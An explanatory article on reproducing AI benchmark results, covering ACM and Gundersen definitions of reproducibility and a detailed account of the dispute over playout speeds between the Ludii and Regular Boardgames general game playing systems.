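# Reproducing AI benchmark results: what fails, and what open code and exact game definitions make checkable

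## What it means to repeat a benchmark result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, assuming that anyone who gives the same test to the same system will get roughly the same score. Many published scores do not meet that assumption. Sometimes the test has changed since publication, the software it needs is no longer available, or two groups have run different tests under the same name. In *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen lists documented problems in areas including image recognition, language processing, time-series forecasting, recommender systems and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

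### What produces a score

For example, a research team might test a program that plays breakthrough, a two-player board game. Each player starts with pawns on the two nearest rows of an 8×8 board. A pawn moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, and captures only diagonally. The first player to bring a pawn to the far row wins. If the program wins 63 of 100 games against a fixed opponent, the team publishes a score of 63 per cent. That score depends on eight things.

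| Part | In the breakthrough test | A change that could move the score |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | The playing program, in one version | A later version looks further ahead |
| Test inputs | The opponent, and who moves first in each of the 100 games | A weaker opponent |
| Environment (the program a system acts in) | The game program, which keeps the board and enforces the rules | A release that lets pawns capture straight ahead |
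| Harness (the code that presents the tasks, collects the outputs and computes the score) | The code that starts each game, passes moves back and forth and counts wins | A crash by the opponent now counts as a win |
| Settings | One second of thinking time per move | Two seconds |
| Ancillary software | Operating system, compiler, libraries | A compiler that produces slower code |
| Hardware | Processor and memory | A faster processor |
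| Chance | Random choices inside both players | A different stream of random numbers |

Most of this list follows Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, who uses "ancillary software" for software the investigators rely on but did not write. The parts also affect each other. With one second per move, a faster processor examines more positions, so the same code plays better. Gundersen, Helmert and Hoos (2024), in *Improving Reproducibility in AI Research*, warn that when an algorithm runs for a fixed time, even small changes in the machine or its software can alter the result. They also cite studies in which the random seed (the number that starts a stream of random numbers), the compiler settings or the operating system substantially changed measured performance.

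If the games are independent and the program's true probability of winning each one is 0.63, chance alone gives the number of wins in 100 games a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.63 × 0.37), or about 4.8. If a second team reruns everything with new random numbers and counts 58 wins, its result is about one standard deviation below the expected 63 and is no sign of a problem.

### The ACM's three terms

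The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines the terms for these checks according to who does the work and whose artifacts they use. An artifact is a digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated, such as software, scripts, input data or raw results.

A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same setup. The breakthrough team could test this by running its 100 games a second time. A result is reproducible if a different team gets it using the original team's artifacts, here the player, the game program and the harness. It is replicable if a different team gets it using artifacts it developed completely independently, here a new game program, a new harness and a new player based on the published description.

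Version 1.0 of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* treats the result of an experiment as a measurement, which a repeat should match within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment. Any differences should leave the paper's main claims standing. A rerun with 58 wins therefore supports the claim that the program beats its opponent more often than not, but hardly supports a claim that it wins at least 60 per cent of the time. Some researchers use a stricter standard. Under the definition in *Overcoming Barriers to Computational Reproducibility* (2026), independent researchers must be able to reproduce published results exactly, so the rerun with 58 wins would be a failure.

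The ACM swapped the meanings of "replicated" and "reproduced" in 2020, which can mislead readers of older papers. Before then, "replicated" meant that another team had obtained the result with the original team's artifacts, and "reproduced" meant that it had done so without them. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that a standards body recommended the change to match usage in other sciences. The ACM did not alter the original documents, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 marks what the ACM now calls a reproduction. Usage also varies outside the ACM. Gundersen's survey of definitions includes one by Drummond from 2009, "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", which is the reverse of the ACM's present usage.

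### Gundersen's account

Gundersen drops the distinction between reproducing and replicating. He calls an experiment reproducible if outside researchers can redo it from whatever documentation the first team shared and reach the same conclusions. He grades each attempt on two scales.

One scale classifies reproductions by what the second team had to work from. In type R1 it had only a written description, in R2 the description and the code, in R3 the description and the data, and in R4 all three. A description alone is often not enough. Gundersen cites a team that tried to reproduce the results of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems, and found that the first paper left out several details it needed. In the later essay, he says that full documentation might have to record up to 42 kinds of choice.

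The other scale records how closely the results agree. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the raw outputs match, which for breakthrough means that each of the 100 games ends as it did before. It is analysis reproducible if the outputs differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion. For example, the program may win a different set of games, but the same statistical test again shows that it is stronger than its opponent. The experiment is interpretation reproducible if a different analysis, such as a rating formula instead of a win rate, still leads to that conclusion. The two scales are combined in a code, such as OR4 for matching outputs obtained with the full documentation, or IR1 for a matching conclusion reached from the text alone.

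The two accounts disagree about the simplest check, in which a second team runs the authors' code on the same hardware and software. The ACM counts this as a reproduction. Gundersen classes it with repeatability and gives it "little if any value", since only the people running the code have changed. He wants variation, because a conclusion that survives new code and new data holds more generally. The ACM partly agrees in its older text, which describes reruns with the authors' artifacts as a weak form of checking, though an important first step. For benchmark scores, such reruns are probably more useful than Gundersen allows. If a replication from the text alone fails, it is unclear at first whether the original claim or the new code is wrong. There is much less room for dispute when the authors' own code doesn't reproduce their reported score.

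### A rerun on a newer release

Neither account clearly settles the common case in which a team gets a different result using a different release of the software. Suppose the original team used release 1.0 of the breakthrough program, but the developers now offer only release 1.1. The second team has the original player and harness, runs the 100 games and counts 41 wins. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 22 wins, which is more than three times the standard deviation of the difference between two such runs. It is less clear whether the team has failed to reproduce the result.

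A second team that runs the original code with release 1.1 instead of release 1.0 has not really attempted a reproduction under the ACM's full definition, which requires the same measuring system under the same operating conditions. It has not attempted a replication either, since it wrote none of the code. The rules for awarding badges are looser. For computer systems conferences, the current wording in sysartifacts' *Badges* requires only that the second team use the authors' artifacts "in part", and sysartifacts' *Available Badges* accepts a setup that is the same "or comparable". Reviewers must then decide whether release 1.1 is comparable to release 1.0.

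The case fits more easily into Gundersen's scheme. Running the same code with different ancillary software introduces variation, so the rerun counts as a proper reproducibility experiment, of type R4 if the original team shared its code, inputs and description. It is harder to classify what varied. Gundersen sorts the causes of irreproducible results into six groups. He puts software libraries and operating systems under implementation, but he puts the properties of an agent's environment, such as the physical laws in a simulator, under observation, together with the data. A game program could go in either group. The second team has changed only the implementation if release 1.1 just runs faster, but if the release lets pawns capture straight ahead, the team has run a different test and its 41 wins can't be compared with the original 63.

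Finding out which of these happened requires comparing the rules in the two releases, which is possible only if both are still available. Until then, it is safest to use "reproduced" only for results obtained with the original code, data and setup, and to name any part that changed, as in "the original player, on release 1.1, won 41 games."

### Reproducibility and validity

Now suppose the second team does find release 1.0 and reproduces the result of every game, including the 63 wins. The score may still be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure what its readers take it to measure. Perhaps the harness awards a win whenever the opponent exceeds its time limit, and the opponent starts so slowly that it forfeits 40 games. Every rerun will return the same 63 wins, but the number will mostly reflect the opponent's start-up time. Exact agreement between reruns is therefore no evidence that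 a score is valid.

Gundersen and colleagues make the same distinction between verification, which is getting the observations again, and validation, which is establishing that the observations support the conclusion. They count badly chosen opponents, tests and metrics among the threats to validity, along with tuning one's own system more than its rivals. In image recognition, for example, Gundersen notes that researchers have reproduced the low error rates of deep neural networks many times, but the claim that these networks outperform humans at vision was still in dispute when he wrote.

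*Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (Kowalski and Szykuła, 2020) reports a subtle bug in every existing version of the board game amazons written in GDL, a language for describing game rules. Many experiments had used those versions. Their measurements could be perfectly reproducible even though the game they tested differs slightly from amazons.

### General game playing

Game Description Language (GDL) comes from general game playing, a branch of AI research in which exact rules matter more than usual. *General game playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) defines a general game playing system as one that accepts a formal description of a game and plays it without human intervention. The computer Deep Blue, by contrast, could play only chess. The idea of general game playing dates from the 1960s, but the field took shape in 2005, when Stanford researchers launched GDL and an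 annual competition that ran until 2016.

A game description contains the rules of one game in a formal language that a program can execute. The reasoner is the program that uses this description to work out the legal moves, the next position and the result. Together, the description and the reasoner serve as the game program in the breakthrough test.

A GDL description consists of logical clauses and must define everything the game uses, because the language has no built-in notion of a board or even of addition. In the tic-tac-toe example in *Game Description Language* (Strass, 2024), one clause says that a marked cell keeps its mark, and two more are needed to say that a blank cell stays blank when a player marks a different one. This approach makes GDL very general but slow, because the reasoner has to derive each position by logical inference. The fastest GDL reasoners first translate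 the clauses into a propositional network, a kind of circuit of logic gates.

Regular Boardgames (RBG), from the University of Wrocław, has boards and pieces built in and represents the rules as a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of allowed sequences. *Regular Boardgames* (Kowalski, Mika and colleagues, 2017) gives the core of a move in breakthrough as `{myPawn} [e] forward ({e} + (left+right) {e,oppPawn})`. Reading from left to right, the reasoner checks for one of the player's own pawns, empties that square and steps forward. The plus sign marks a choice. Either the new square is empty, or the reasoner shifts one square left or right and must find an empty square or an enemy pawn there. From the starting position this gives White 22 moves, eight straight and fourteen diagonal. RBG comes with an interpreter, which works through the description during play, and a compiler,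 which turns the description into a C++ program beforehand.

Ludii, from Maastricht University, takes the opposite approach. Its developers set out to model 1,000 traditional games, and they build descriptions out of ludemes, ready-made game concepts with English names. The entire rule for a move in tic-tac-toe is `(to Mover (empty))`. Behind each ludeme stands a piece of Java code. Ludii also covers games with dice or hidden information, which RBG does not. It is source-available, meaning that outsiders can read the code but the licence restricts what they may do with it. Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019), in *Ludii*, offered for download the exact version behind their results, which is the remedy for the problem of the newer release. They also counted the tokens, roughly the words and symbols, in descriptions of the same games:

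| Game | GDL | RBG | Ludii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 381 | 101 | 24 |
| Breakthrough | 670 | 134 | 72 |
| Chess | 4,392 | 641 | 548 |

The drawback of the short Ludii descriptions is that much of each game's logic sits in a language with a few thousand keywords. The counts also need some caution, because when Kowalski and Szykuła tried to recover the Ludii team's method in a comparison of this kind, every straightforward way of counting gave different numbers.

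Speed is the other usual basis for comparing such systems. Many game-playing programs choose a move by playing out large numbers of games from the current position, so a program with a faster reasoner generally plays better. The standard test uses random playouts, in which the reasoner lists the legal moves and the test program picks one with equal probability, repeating this until the game ends. The score is the number of games finished per second. Some papers count positions per second instead, and converting between the two requires the average length of a game. Kowalski and Szykuła add that descriptions of the test often omit details such as whether the program computes the players' final scores after each game.

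A measured speed depends mainly on the reasoner and the machine, and only loosely on the language. On breakthrough, Kowalski and colleagues measured about 4,700 positions per second for GDL with a traditional logic reasoner and about 176,000 with a propositional network. They measured about 371,000 for RBG with its interpreter and 1.29 million with its compiler. The more recent *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2025) reports 50,977 complete games of breakthrough per second for RBG and 3,365 for Ludii. Both sets of figures come from the group that built RBG. In 2019, the Ludii developers' *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems* and the RBG developers' *A note on the empirical comparison of RBG and Ludii* reached opposite conclusions about which system was faster.

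## The dispute over the speed of Ludii and Regular Boardgames

Ludii and RBG both appeared in 2019, and each team reported that its system ran games faster than GDL. Piette and colleagues, from the Ludii team, made the first systematic comparison of the two. They ran random playouts in 14 games on one core of an Intel i7-8650U laptop processor, for ten minutes per test. They timed Ludii, RBG's interpreter and RBG's compiler, and also gave GDL figures for the eight games that had a GDL version.

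Ludii beat the interpreter in every game except breakthrough, and the compiler in every game except breakthrough and English draughts. In chess, Chinese checkers and reversi, Ludii led compiled RBG by 3 per cent or less, and the paper does not report how much the figures varied between runs. The gap was much larger in Arimaa, a board game in which a player takes up to four steps per turn. Ludii completed 714 random games per second, while compiled RBG needed about nine seconds for a single game, a ratio of nearly 6,500. In chess, Ludii completed 720 games per second and GDL 0.06, which would make Ludii 12,000 times faster.

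Piette and colleagues offered little explanation for these ratios. They suggested that RBG did well at breakthrough because its description of that game uses only basic operations on the board. For Arimaa, they noted that RBG's developers had fixed the pieces' starting position in their own test to limit the number of moves, and that Ludii did not need this restriction.

### The rerun with Ludii 0.3.0

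The RBG team asked for the version of Ludii behind these figures, but says the Ludii team neither shared it nor discussed whether the comparison was correct. In *A note on the recent empirical evaluation of RBG and Ludii*, Kowalski, Mika and colleagues (2019) therefore tested the publicly available Ludii 0.3.0 against RBG 1.0 on one core of an Intel i7-4790 desktop processor. Each RBG test ran for at least ten minutes, and each GDL figure is the average of ten one-minute runs. The team timed Ludii with a menu option because its command-line test was undocumented.

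RBG was faster in ten of the twelve games that both systems could run, and Ludii was faster in gomoku and hex. In chess, RBG was 37 times as fast as Ludii, and even GDL was three times as fast as Ludii. The table shows both teams' results for five games, in playouts per second. "Whole" means that a player's full turn counts as one move, and "split" means that it counts as several.

| Game | RBG (Ludii team) | Ludii (Ludii team) | GDL (Ludii team) | RBG (RBG team) | Ludii 0.3.0 (RBG team) | GDL (RBG team) |
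|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 714 | 720 | 0.06 | 523 | 14 | 45 |
| Arimaa | 0.11 | 714 | – | 0.14 whole, 666 split | 446 split | – |
| Connect-4 | 84,124 | 94,077 | 13,664 | 190,171 | 63,427 | 45,894 |
| Reversi | 2,012 | 2,081 | 203 | 8,682 | 1,312 | 373 |
| Amazons | 625 | 4,349 | 185 | 569 whole, 8,798 split | 3,859 split | 4 whole, 365 split |

The two teams used different machines, so small differences between the two halves of the table mean little. In breakthrough, hex and tic-tac-toe, where the rules matched and nobody disputes the RBG figures, RBG ran 17 to 32 per cent faster on the critics' desktop than on the Ludii team's laptop. This difference in hardware can't explain changes by a factor of two, let alone 50.

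### Different games under the same name

The critics objected mainly that most of the tests had compared different games. They counted two games as the same only if their positions and moves corresponded one to one. By that standard, just five of the 14 games matched between RBG 1.0 and Ludii 0.3.0: breakthrough, Connect-4, hex, reversi and tic-tac-toe.

In six of the other nine games, Ludii used a split-move variant, which treats the parts of a turn as separate moves. In Amazons, for example, a player moves a queen and then shoots an arrow. The playout test lists every legal move before picking one. Suppose a player has 50 possible queen moves and 20 possible shots after each. A program that treats the turn as one move must list 1,000 combinations, but one that splits the turn can reach the same position after listing 50 queen moves and 20 shots, or 70 in total.

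Kowalski and colleagues ran both variants on RBG and found that splitting the turn made amazons about 15 times faster and Arimaa almost 5,000 times faster. Arimaa gains so much because a position can have more than 200,000 possible turns but only about 20 single steps. When both systems ran the split variants, RBG led by 8,798 to 3,859 in amazons and by 666 to 446 in Arimaa. RBG 1.0 already contained a split version of amazons, which the Ludii team had not used.

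Ludii 0.3.0 also left out rules that take time to compute. Its version of Arimaa did not enforce the rule that a turn must change the position. Its international draughts did not require players to capture as many pieces as possible. In its mill game, players could capture pieces that the usual rules protect. In its Chinese checkers, a player could force a draw at almost any moment by jumping back and forth over one piece.

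The remaining three games with mismatched rules were chess, double chess and gomoku. In chess, Ludii 0.3.0 handled *en passant* captures wrongly and treated the choice of a promoted piece as a separate move. Ludii's only version of double chess, which uses a larger board, treated the king as an ordinary piece and had no castling. The gomoku rules differed only in whether a row of more than five stones wins, which the critics considered minor. RBG's speed was similar under both rules, and Ludii was much faster than RBG in both teams' tests.

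The critics wrote several new RBG game descriptions to resemble Ludii's variants but did not copy what they regarded as bugs, so their figures for Arimaa, chess, English draughts, the mill game and skirmish (the chess variant with an ordinary king) still compare slightly different games. In chess this probably matters little to the conclusion, because a few faulty pawn rules are unlikely to explain a 37-fold gap. The differences could matter more in Arimaa, where RBG was only about 50% faster. The critics note that Ludii's faulty traps and rabbit moves made its random games shorter on average, which would help Ludii.

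### Errors in the RBG and GDL figures

Different rules can't explain why the results also changed in games whose rules matched. Of those five games, the Ludii team had found Ludii faster in four, while the critics found RBG faster in four. The faster system changed from Ludii to RBG in Connect-4, reversi and tic-tac-toe.

The critics said the Ludii team's RBG figures for Connect-4 and reversi were wrong. They ran the same RBG code and got about 2.3 times as many playouts per second in Connect-4 and 4.3 times as many in reversi. In both games, the Ludii team had reported an RBG speed just below Ludii's. The charge that these RBG figures were wrong is the easiest to test, since RBG 1.0 is public and the critics published the commands for running it. They did not find out what caused the errors. The tic-tac-toe result is less clear. Ludii went from 34 per cent faster than RBG to about 20 per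 cent slower, which could be due to differences in the machines, the Ludii versions or the timing methods.

The Ludii team also apparently copied the GDL column from older results obtained on different hardware. The team wrote that it had run all its experiments on the i7 laptop processor, but all eight GDL figures exactly match those in an early version of the paper *Ludii*. For that version, Piette and colleagues reported using a Xeon server processor with 2 GB of memory. The critics call the Xeon slower, although for chess the small memory probably mattered more.

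The early version of *Ludii* reports that the propositional network for chess did not fit in the available memory, so Piette and colleagues used the GGP-Base Prover, a slower engine that works directly on the logical clauses. The chess ratio in that version was even larger, at almost 18,000. The later comparison with RBG repeated the figure of 0.06 without this explanation. The critics found another chess description in the same public repository, adapted it to the fifty-move rule and ran it as a propositional network on a machine with 16 GB of memory, where it completed 45 games per second.

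This change of engine was the biggest factor in the reversal in chess. GDL's figure rose 750-fold, while Ludii's fell about 51-fold. Even if Ludii had kept its original 720 games per second, its speed advantage over GDL would have shrunk from 12,000 times to 16 times.

### The token counts

The Ludii team concluded from their token counts that Ludii's descriptions needed about a third as many tokens as RBG's. Kowalski and Szykuła could not work out how the tokens were counted, and the published table contains at least one inconsistency. For the mill game, it lists 103 tokens for Ludii and 296 for RBG, a ratio of 0.35, but gives the ratio as 0.15.

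The counts for Ludii also varied widely between papers. Its chess description had 298 tokens in the early version of *Ludii*, 186 in the comparison with RBG and 548 in the later version of *Ludii*. Without the descriptions, readers can't tell how much of the change comes from new rules and how much from a new way of counting. The general conclusion still holds, since even 548 is below RBG's 641, but the advantage for chess is slight.

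### Evidence about the unreleased version

Kowalski and colleagues never examined the version of Ludii that produced the original figures. They could show that the rules in release 0.3.0 differed from RBG's, but they had to infer that the earlier version had the same faults. They found it hard to believe that a private version had once contained the correct rules for the disputed games, because no public version did. They also noted that the public version ran most games at about the original speed, which suggested that little had changed.

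Their second argument has a weakness, because it treats both similar and different speeds as evidence of faulty rules. The critics took similar speeds as evidence that the unreleased version had the same faulty rules as release 0.3.0. But chess and the mill game ran far more slowly in release 0.3.0 than in the original comparison, and the critics took this as a sign that the unreleased version had used even simpler rules. Piette and colleagues wrote that they had optimised the game descriptions in the early version of *Ludii* for performance at the expense of clarity and generality, so a later release with more general descriptions could be slower even with identical rules.

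For individual games, the published papers provide better evidence than this general argument. The case of amazons is settled, because the original paper by Piette and colleagues printed both descriptions in full, and they don't match. The Ludii description has a player move a queen on even-numbered turns and shoot on odd-numbered ones, while the RBG description combines the two in a single move. The GDL figure of 185 playouts per second probably came from a split version too, since the critics got only 4 with whole turns.

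Ludii almost certainly used a split version of Arimaa. If it had listed 200,000 possible turns in each position, playing 714 games per second would have required listing more than 1.4 billion turns per second, even at only ten turns per game, and one core of a laptop processor could not do that in Java.

The chess used in the test may have been a simplified version. Its speed of 720 games per second is close to the 636 that release 0.3.0 achieved in skirmish, and its description was only a third as long as the later one. But both facts also fit the Ludii team's remark that optimised descriptions tend to be shorter, so neither proves that rules were missing.

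The original figure for the mill game is harder to defend. The early version of *Ludii* lists 5,121 playouts per second for nine men's morris, another name for the mill game. The comparison with RBG gives 72,734, and release 0.3.0 ran at 2,467. A fourteenfold rise followed by a thirtyfold fall suggests that the 72,734 figure came from a different ruleset or a mistake. For Chinese checkers and the two draughts games, the only evidence is that later releases had split moves and faulty rules.

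The critics also had an interest in the outcome, since they had built RBG. They chose how to time Ludii, and in all five matched games it ran more slowly for them than for its developers, even though RBG ran faster on their machine than on the developers'. They argued that even if the unreleased version of Ludii were twice as fast as the public one, the overall result would be the same. Their table mostly supports this. Doubling all of Ludii's figures would put it ahead in tic-tac-toe and Arimaa, as well as in gomoku and hex, where it already led, but RBG would still lead in the other eight games.

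### The Ludii team's revised figures

Piette and colleagues came closest to replying in the version of the paper *Ludii* that they published at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Its main text does not mention the critique, but its figures largely agree with it. In chess, Ludii now completed 14 games per second and RBG 704, making RBG about 50 times as fast, a larger gap than the critics had found. Piette and colleagues attributed this gap to deliberate trade-offs in Ludii's design.

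They also remeasured RBG on the same model of processor as in 2019. It completed 174,034 games of Connect-4 and 7,434 games of reversi per second, about 2.1 and 3.7 times the original figures. The critics were therefore right about both errors. At these speeds, RBG would have been faster than Ludii in both games in the original comparison, whatever the rules of the other games.

Kowalski and Szykuła acknowledged that the update matched the games better and that its conclusions mostly agreed with their own, but they said some problems remained. One was that the GDL column had not changed. With GDL still at 0.06, Ludii appeared to be more than 200 times faster than GDL at chess, although the critics had measured GDL as three times faster than Ludii. The revised paper did remove the most serious obstacle to checking, because outsiders could now download the version tested.

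### Later comparisons

In June 2020, the RBG team repeated the comparison with newer software in *Efficient Reasoning in Regular Boardgames* (Kowalski, Miernik and colleagues, 2020). They tested RBG 1.2, Ludii 0.9.3, a GDL propositional network and Ai Ai, a program whose games are mostly hand-written Java code. RBG was 6 to 41 times faster than Ludii in the 14 games that both could run. In chess, Ludii had improved from 14 to 88 games per second and was now about twice as fast as GDL. Of the ten games that both Ludii and GDL could run, Ludii was faster in six and GDL in four.

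Some hand-written code was faster than RBG. Ai Ai was faster in several games, including Connect-4 and hex, and the RBG team's own specialised program for breakthrough was 3.6 times as fast as the code that RBG generated. Kowalski and colleagues therefore claimed only that RBG was the fastest of the systems that use an abstract description language. They also marked every game whose rules they knew to differ, which affected six of Ludii's 14 figures. They judged these differences too small to spoil the comparison, but admitted that this judgment rested on their own opinion and some internal tests.

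A change to Ludii in 2021 made the measurements harder to interpret. In *Optimised Playout Implementations for the Ludii General Game System*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a random playout does not need a full list of legal moves in every position. In chess, for example, a program has to reject any move that leaves the player's own king under attack, and checking this for every move is slow. Ludii can instead pick a move at random, check only that move, and pick again if it is illegal. This does not change the probabilities of the resulting random games. In 145 rulesets where a shortcut of this kind applies, the median speed-up was 5.08 times, and the speed-up in Go was 34 times.

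These shortcuts are useful for a program that spends most of its time on playouts, but they mean that two systems with the same number of playouts per second may have done different amounts of work. A search program also still needs the full lists to build a tree of possible moves. Soemers and colleagues reported the exact code revision they used and gave results with and without the shortcuts, so their own comparison is clear. A later comparison would have to state which kind of playout it timed.

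The most recent figures come from the paper on Regular Games (RG), which the RBG team designed as a successor to RBG. Miernik and colleagues ran RG, RBG and Ludii on an AMD Ryzen 9 3950X and averaged three one-minute runs for each game. RG completed 1,572 games of chess per second, RBG 995 and Ludii 113. The table below gives the chess results from all five comparisons.

| Comparison | Ludii | RBG | GDL | RBG's speed relative to Ludii |
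|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludii team, 2019 | 720 | 714 | 0.06 | 0.99 times |
| RBG team, 2019 | 14 | 523 | 45 | 37 times |
| Ludii team, 2020 | 14 | 704 | 0.06 | 50 times |
| RBG team, June 2020 | 88 | 935 | 43 | 11 times |
| RBG team, November 2025 | 113 | 995 | – | 9 times |

The 2025 paper is more open about rule differences than any of the earlier papers. Where the two systems have different versions of a game, the table labels each row with the system whose rules it follows. A separate mark shows where Ludii's rules still have known differences, and a note describes some of them. In chess, for instance, Ludii still treats choosing the piece a pawn promotes to as a separate move.

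In Alquerque, a relative of draughts, the measured speed gap depends on which rules each system uses. RBG completed 79,312 games per second under its own rules and 15,962 under Ludii's, while Ludii completed 1,981 under Ludii's rules. RBG is therefore about eight times as fast when both systems use the same rules. Comparing each system's default version, as the 2019 comparison did, would have made RBG appear about 40 times as fast.

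RBG completed 113,718 games of standard gomoku per second in June 2020 but 22,458 in 2025, about a fifth as many. This is puzzling because RBG was faster in chess, breakthrough and Connect-4 on the newer machine than it had been in 2020. Miernik and colleagues do not explain the drop in the paper or its appendix.

According to the 2020 paper, RBG owed most of its speed in gomoku to an optimisation for games in which the set of legal moves only shrinks. Once a program has listed all the empty points on a gomoku board, it can cross off one point after each move instead of making a new list. Without this optimisation, RBG played only 7,101 games per second. A later release of RBG or a change to the game description could have partly disabled it and lowered the speed, but the new figure is still three times 7,101, so this can't fully explain the drop unless something else became faster. Running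 the 2020 and 2025 versions of RBG on the same machine would show whether the software is responsible.

The drop also narrowed RBG's lead over Ludii, whose speed in gomoku rose from 4,091 to 19,603 over the same period. RBG went from being 28 times as fast as Ludii to 15 per cent faster. Ludii's 2021 shortcuts apply to several games, including gomoku, and may account for much of the rise, but Miernik and colleagues do not say whether their Ludii tests used them.

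### Seven recommendations

Kowalski and Szykuła ended their 2020 account of the dispute with seven recommendations for future comparisons. Most of these correspond to a specific failure in the dispute or in earlier research. When they presented the work at a workshop, they also asked how to fit so much technical detail into a short paper so that reviewers can check it, but they left the question open.

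1. Provide the exact game descriptions. The Ludii team printed only the one for amazons, so outsiders could not inspect the other 13. For GDL, the name of a game is not enough either, because public repositories contain several descriptions of the same game that run at very different speeds.

2. Make sure that the descriptions are equivalent, and define what that means. Nine of the 14 games failed this test. Kowalski and Szykuła suggest comparing perft results, which count all legal move sequences to a fixed depth, as well as the average length and scores of random games. A perft count of depth one would have exposed the difference in amazons immediately.

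3. Choose test games that overlap as much as possible with those in related work. Authors tend to favour games that suit their own system, and the nine earlier GDL studies that Kowalski and Szykuła reviewed had only tic-tac-toe in common. The RBG team's rerun fell somewhat short of this standard itself, since it left out Chinese checkers and international draughts and replaced double chess with skirmish.

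4. Report the hardware, the operating system and the versions of key software. The Ludii team gave these details for Ludii and RBG, except for the operating system, but its GDL figures came from another machine that the paper did not mention.

5. Run the tests on an idle machine, because background programs slow them down. Nobody has shown that this happened in the dispute. It is one possible cause of the low RBG figures for Connect-4 and reversi, though only a very busy machine would slow a program to a quarter of its speed.

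6. If a test should use only one core, enforce the limit. Java often reclaims unused memory on separate threads, so a Ludii test can use several cores even when the playouts run on one. Compiled RBG has no such help. Both teams reported single-core tests, but only the RBG team explained how to enforce the restriction, with a Linux command that ties a program to one core.

7. Ask the developers of the other system whether the test uses it correctly. RBG's developers would probably have noticed that two of their figures were far too low. They had asked the Ludii team for help with their own rerun and, by their account, received none. For the June 2020 comparison, Stephen Tavener, the developer of Ai Ai, explained to them how to run its speed test.

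## When two programs play the same game

Much of the 2019 dispute was about whether Ludii and RBG had run the same games. Answering that question for any two programs requires a definition of "same game" that ignores the game's name, the board's appearance and the language used to describe the game.

Researchers in general game playing use game trees to define when two games are the same. A game tree starts at the opening position, and each position branches to a new one for every legal move until the game ends. If two orders of moves lead to the same arrangement of pieces, the tree contains that arrangement twice. Kowalski, Mika and colleagues (2021), in *Split Moves for Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, call two games isomorphic if the positions in their trees correspond one to one. Corresponding positions must have corresponding moves and the same player to move, and corresponding endings must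 give each player the same score in both games.

The Ludii team has used nearly the same criteria. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* that Ludii's language can express an equivalent of any finite game. Their definition of equivalence also covers games with dice or hidden cards. Each chance event must have the same probability in both games, and a player must be unable to tell two positions apart in one game exactly when they can't tell the corresponding positions apart in the other.

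Games that look different can meet this definition. Suppose two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. In a square with the rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, the eight winning trios are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. The number game therefore has the same tree as tic-tac-toe.

### Rules that a name leaves open

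Programs that share the name of a game often have different game trees. Turn limits are a common reason, because a test with random moves needs some rule to stop endless games. GDL descriptions of chess commonly end the game after 200 turns, as Kowalski and colleagues noted in 2019. Ludii used the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Random chess games under that rule last 316 moves on average, counting each player's moves separately, so a limit of 200 cuts many of them short.

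Differences in a game's rules can have a large effect on speed. Miernik and colleagues tested several traditional games under two sets of rules that differed mainly in their turn limits. In pretwa, a relative of Alquerque, their RG system completed 273,431 games per second under RBG's rules and 40,084 under Ludii's.

Programs also handle repeated positions differently. In official chess, a player may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. A program can offer the claim as an extra move, end the game automatically or ignore the rule, and each choice produces a different game tree. The program Ai Ai implements threefold repetition in chess and Arimaa. Kowalski and colleagues describe this rule as requiring a lot of computation.

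In draughts, the differences often concern captures and promotion. Ludii 0.3.0 let a player begin a series of captures with one piece and continue it with another. In international draughts, it also promoted a piece as soon as it reached the last row, whereas the usual rules promote a piece only if its move ends there.

A game may keep its name even when its goal changes. Miernik and colleagues list a "king capture" version of chess, which RBG played at 11,062 games per second, compared with 995 for ordinary chess. In the king capture version, the program does not need to check whether each move leaves the player's own king under attack.

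### Splitting a turn in amazons

In Amazons, a change in the game tree can matter a lot even when human players would hardly notice it. Each player has four queens on a 10×10 board. On each turn, a player moves a queen and then shoots an arrow from its new square. The arrow permanently blocks the square where it lands. A player who can't move loses.

At the start, White's four queens have 20 possible moves each, 80 in total. Combining these moves with the possible shots gives 2,176 turns. A program that splits the turn instead lists the 80 queen moves, then an average of about 27 shots. In a 2020 comparison, Kowalski and colleagues timed several ways of dividing the turn, using the same release of RBG and changing only a few lines of the game description.

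| Version of amazons | Separate moves in one turn | Playouts per second | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Queen move and shot together | 2,781 | 1.0 |
| Two-way split | Queen move; shot | 18,084 | 6.5 |
| Other two-way split | Choice of queen and direction; everything else | 18,108 | 6.5 |
| Five-way split | Queen; its direction; its distance; direction of shot; distance of shot | 38,694 | 13.9 |

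The gain also depends on the reasoner. In the 2019 tests, the two-way split made the GDL propositional network about 90 times faster. In the 2025 tests by Miernik and colleagues, the split made RBG 8.2 times faster and RG 5.7 times faster. No fixed factor can therefore correct a comparison between a split and an ordinary version.

Moves in Amazons are unusually easy to split. After moving, a queen can always shoot, because the square it has just left is empty. The five-way version needs only one extra check, that the chosen queen has an empty square next to it. In chess, a player who first chooses a piece may find that it is blocked, or that moving it would expose the king. The program must then either check for this in advance, which can take as much computation as listing all the full moves, or back up and try another piece.

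Splitting also changes how likely a random player is to make each move. Suppose a player has two pieces, one with a single legal move and the other with three. In the ordinary game, a random player chooses among four moves, so each has a probability of 1/4. In the split game, the random player first chooses a piece and then one of its moves. The first piece's only move has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/6. If only the first piece's move wins, random play wins 25 per cent of the time in the ordinary game and 50 per cent in the split one.

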